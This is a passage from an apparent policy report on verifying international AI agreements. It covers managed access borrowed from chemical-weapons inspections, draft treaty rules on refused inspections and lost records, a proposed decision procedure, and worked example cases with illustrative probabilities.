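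It would be safer to deposit only the less sensitive records, such as chip-usage logs, and keep the checkpoints in sealed storage at the developer's site. For sensitive data, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests encrypted storage in the owner's country, small random samples, and storage periods of perhaps only days. Such short periods could leave nothing for a later investigation. One compromise would be to forbid deletion until inspectors have checked the records and approved their deletion in writing. The developer could also use this approval to show that a later deletion was authorised.

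### Managed access, from chemical plants to data centres

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state can't refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to offer another way of clearing up the suspicion. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

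The duty to offer an alternative makes a refusal easier to interpret. A state with a real secret in one room can refuse entry and suggest another test, but that secret wouldn't explain rejecting every test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no state has ever used a challenge inspection, so the procedure remains untested in practice.

Several of the Convention's protective measures have plausible AI equivalents:

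| Chemical site | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Covering sensitive equipment | Running an agreed test without showing inspectors the code |
| Removing confidential papers | Removing storage drives before chips go to a neutral site for inspection |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Reporting only whether a run exceeded the limit |
| Letting inspectors choose a few buildings | Letting inspectors choose a few chips or stretches of training |

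Supervised testing could take place on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have vetted and disconnected from outside networks. The developer brings its files, the inspectors run the agreed test, and only the result leaves the cluster. A yes-or-no result is a single bit, far too little to reveal a large model's weights, which fill terabytes.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects inspection methods that protect privacy to answer most objections about secrecy. Baker cites the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Some developers would still worry about having inspectors near their computers, and the methods need more development. Cryptography alone isn't yet enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated in 2025 that one method of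 proving what a model computed without revealing its weights took about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model.

Even so, a credible offer of managed access matters a great deal. In the earlier illustrative calculation, it cut the share of compliant developers that refused access from 30% to 5%.

### What the AI proposals say about refusals and gaps

Proposals for verifying AI agreements barely address what a refusal of access would prove. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that inspections and transcript audits need the suspected state's approval, and leaves how to handle non-compliance to future work.

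*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests in a footnote that inspectors could presume a violation from a lack of cooperation, "as in nuclear non-proliferation", or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The nuclear comparison goes too far, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board didn't find that Iran or North Korea had diverted material when it found them in non-compliance. For ambiguous evidence, the study lists increasingly severe steps that inspectors can take: ask for clarification, investigate one site closely, demand more intrusive access, or have the chips switched off. Governments could also impose a partial penalty to deter a state from hiding one large violation among many doubtful incidents. This would punish some compliant states too, though less severely than a full penalty.

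The most detailed draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². None of its 15 articles says what a refused inspection or a lost record proves, but several rules come close:

- **Before training.** If inspectors don't get sufficient access to the data, the treaty's technical body may forbid a monitored run. The state must also supply checkpoints on request, though the article sets no period for keeping them.
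- **Missing chips.** A broken or discarded chip counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged certification of its destruction.
- **Uncertain use.** If inspectors can't get enough assurance about what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.
- **Suspected sites.** The state must open a site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. Officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.

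The rules on missing chips and uncertain use are especially useful because they protect other states without an accusation of a violation. The inspection rule has a major weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself without formally refusing one. Searching vehicles also does not stop an engineer from deleting files during the 24 hours.

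The silence about refusals is dangerous because the draft allows sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of forbidden development, without specifying whether a refusal counts as such evidence. Another article assumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, but this assumption covers only the purpose of a run. Someone must still show that the run took place.

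### A decision procedure

The following procedure, which no treaty contains, combines the duty to offer managed access with the conditions that human rights, trade and arbitration tribunals share.

1. Was the request specific, and did the inspecting body have the authority to make it?
2. Did a rule or preservation notice require the party to keep the item or show it?
3. Did the party control the item?
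4. Did the inspectors offer managed access, or another way to answer the same question?
5. Does the party's explanation survive checking?
6. Does independent evidence point to the same breach?

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The request was vague or unauthorised, or the party had no duty | No penalty or inference, but inspectors may make a better request |
| Somebody else controlled the item | The request goes to whoever controls it |
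| The inspectors offered only full access | They offer managed access before drawing a conclusion |
| The explanation survives checking | An unable-to-verify finding and closer monitoring. A careless party also pays to reconstruct the record |
| The explanation fails, but no independent evidence exists | A penalty for the refusal or spoliation, an unable-to-verify finding, and limits on the chips |
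| The explanation fails, and independent evidence supports the accusation | An adverse inference as well, and a finding of breach if all the evidence together meets the standard of proof |

Under this procedure, a violator that leaves no other trace escapes a finding of breach. This is a drawback, but estimating the likelihood of a breach from the refusal alone would require refusal rates that nobody has measured. Limits on the chips reduce what such a violator gains. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 10,000 chips costs about $480,000 a day. A developer that refused access can end the limits by accepting the test. If a developer's records are truly gone, it doesn't have that option, so the limits should end once inspectors can monitor the chips' future use.

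Independent evidence has to come from sources that the party can't easily shut off. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, energy use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. They caution that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

### The example cases

**The developer refuses access.** The inspecting body asks for one data centre's chip-usage logs and checkpoints from 1 March to 11 April. The developer has the files, and the agreement authorises the request and requires the developer to cooperate. Inspectors offer to run a single test on a trusted cluster and take away only a yes-or-no result. The developer still refuses, saying it fears leaks. That explanation is weak because it let an outside auditor test the same model under the same conditions a year earlier.

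If inspectors have no further evidence, the developer faces the penalty for refusing and the inspectors limit its chips. With the earlier illustrative figures, the probability of an over-limit run is 80%. Suppose an engineer then describes the run, and such testimony is five times as likely if the run took place as if it didn't. The probability rises to 95%, and a finding of breach becomes reasonable even under a demanding standard of proof. The power readings don't count again, because the starting estimate of 20% already took them into account.

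Under the laws in force in December 2026, the procedure for the missing checkpoints would usually stop at the question of whether the developer had a duty to keep them. If the software overwrote them before the preservation notice of 20 April, and the developer had no earlier reason to expect an inquiry, the loss does not support an adverse inference.

Under an agreement with daily commitments, the developer would have had to keep the files until inspectors released them. Suppose its entries list a dozen small runs, and the checkpoints disappeared on 21 April. If repair records confirm a storage failure, the result is an unable-to-verify finding, and inspectors try to re-run the missing stretches. If the records show that an engineer deleted the files to defeat the inspection, the developer incurs the penalty for spoliation. A chip snapshot that matches none of the declared runs would be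 independent evidence of another run. Inspectors would still need power readings or chip-hours to show that this run exceeded the limit.

**The state forbids the developer to cooperate.** The developer has the files but can't lawfully show them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the state owes the inspectors access, so it should answer for the refusal. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), when Swiss law prevented a company from producing bank records. The Court held that dismissing the company's case was too harsh because the company had tried in good faith to comply, but it allowed the trial judge to draw unfavourable inferences about particular events.

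A state may block inspectors without knowing what the developer did. Suppose 60% of states would do so if their developer had made the run, and 40% if it hadn't. If inspectors initially put the probability of the run at 20%, a refusal would raise it to only 27%. Inspectors should find out whether the ban predates their request, whether it covers all foreign visitors and whether the developer asked for it. If the developer lobbied for the ban the day after the request, it is partly responsible for the refusal.

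The state can still offer alternatives, such as sending a random selection of chips, without their storage drives, to a neutral site. If it refuses these too, it has broken its duty to give access, and other states can restrict its chip imports until inspectors can verify what its data centres are doing. Those states would need separate evidence to find that the state ordered or knew about the run.
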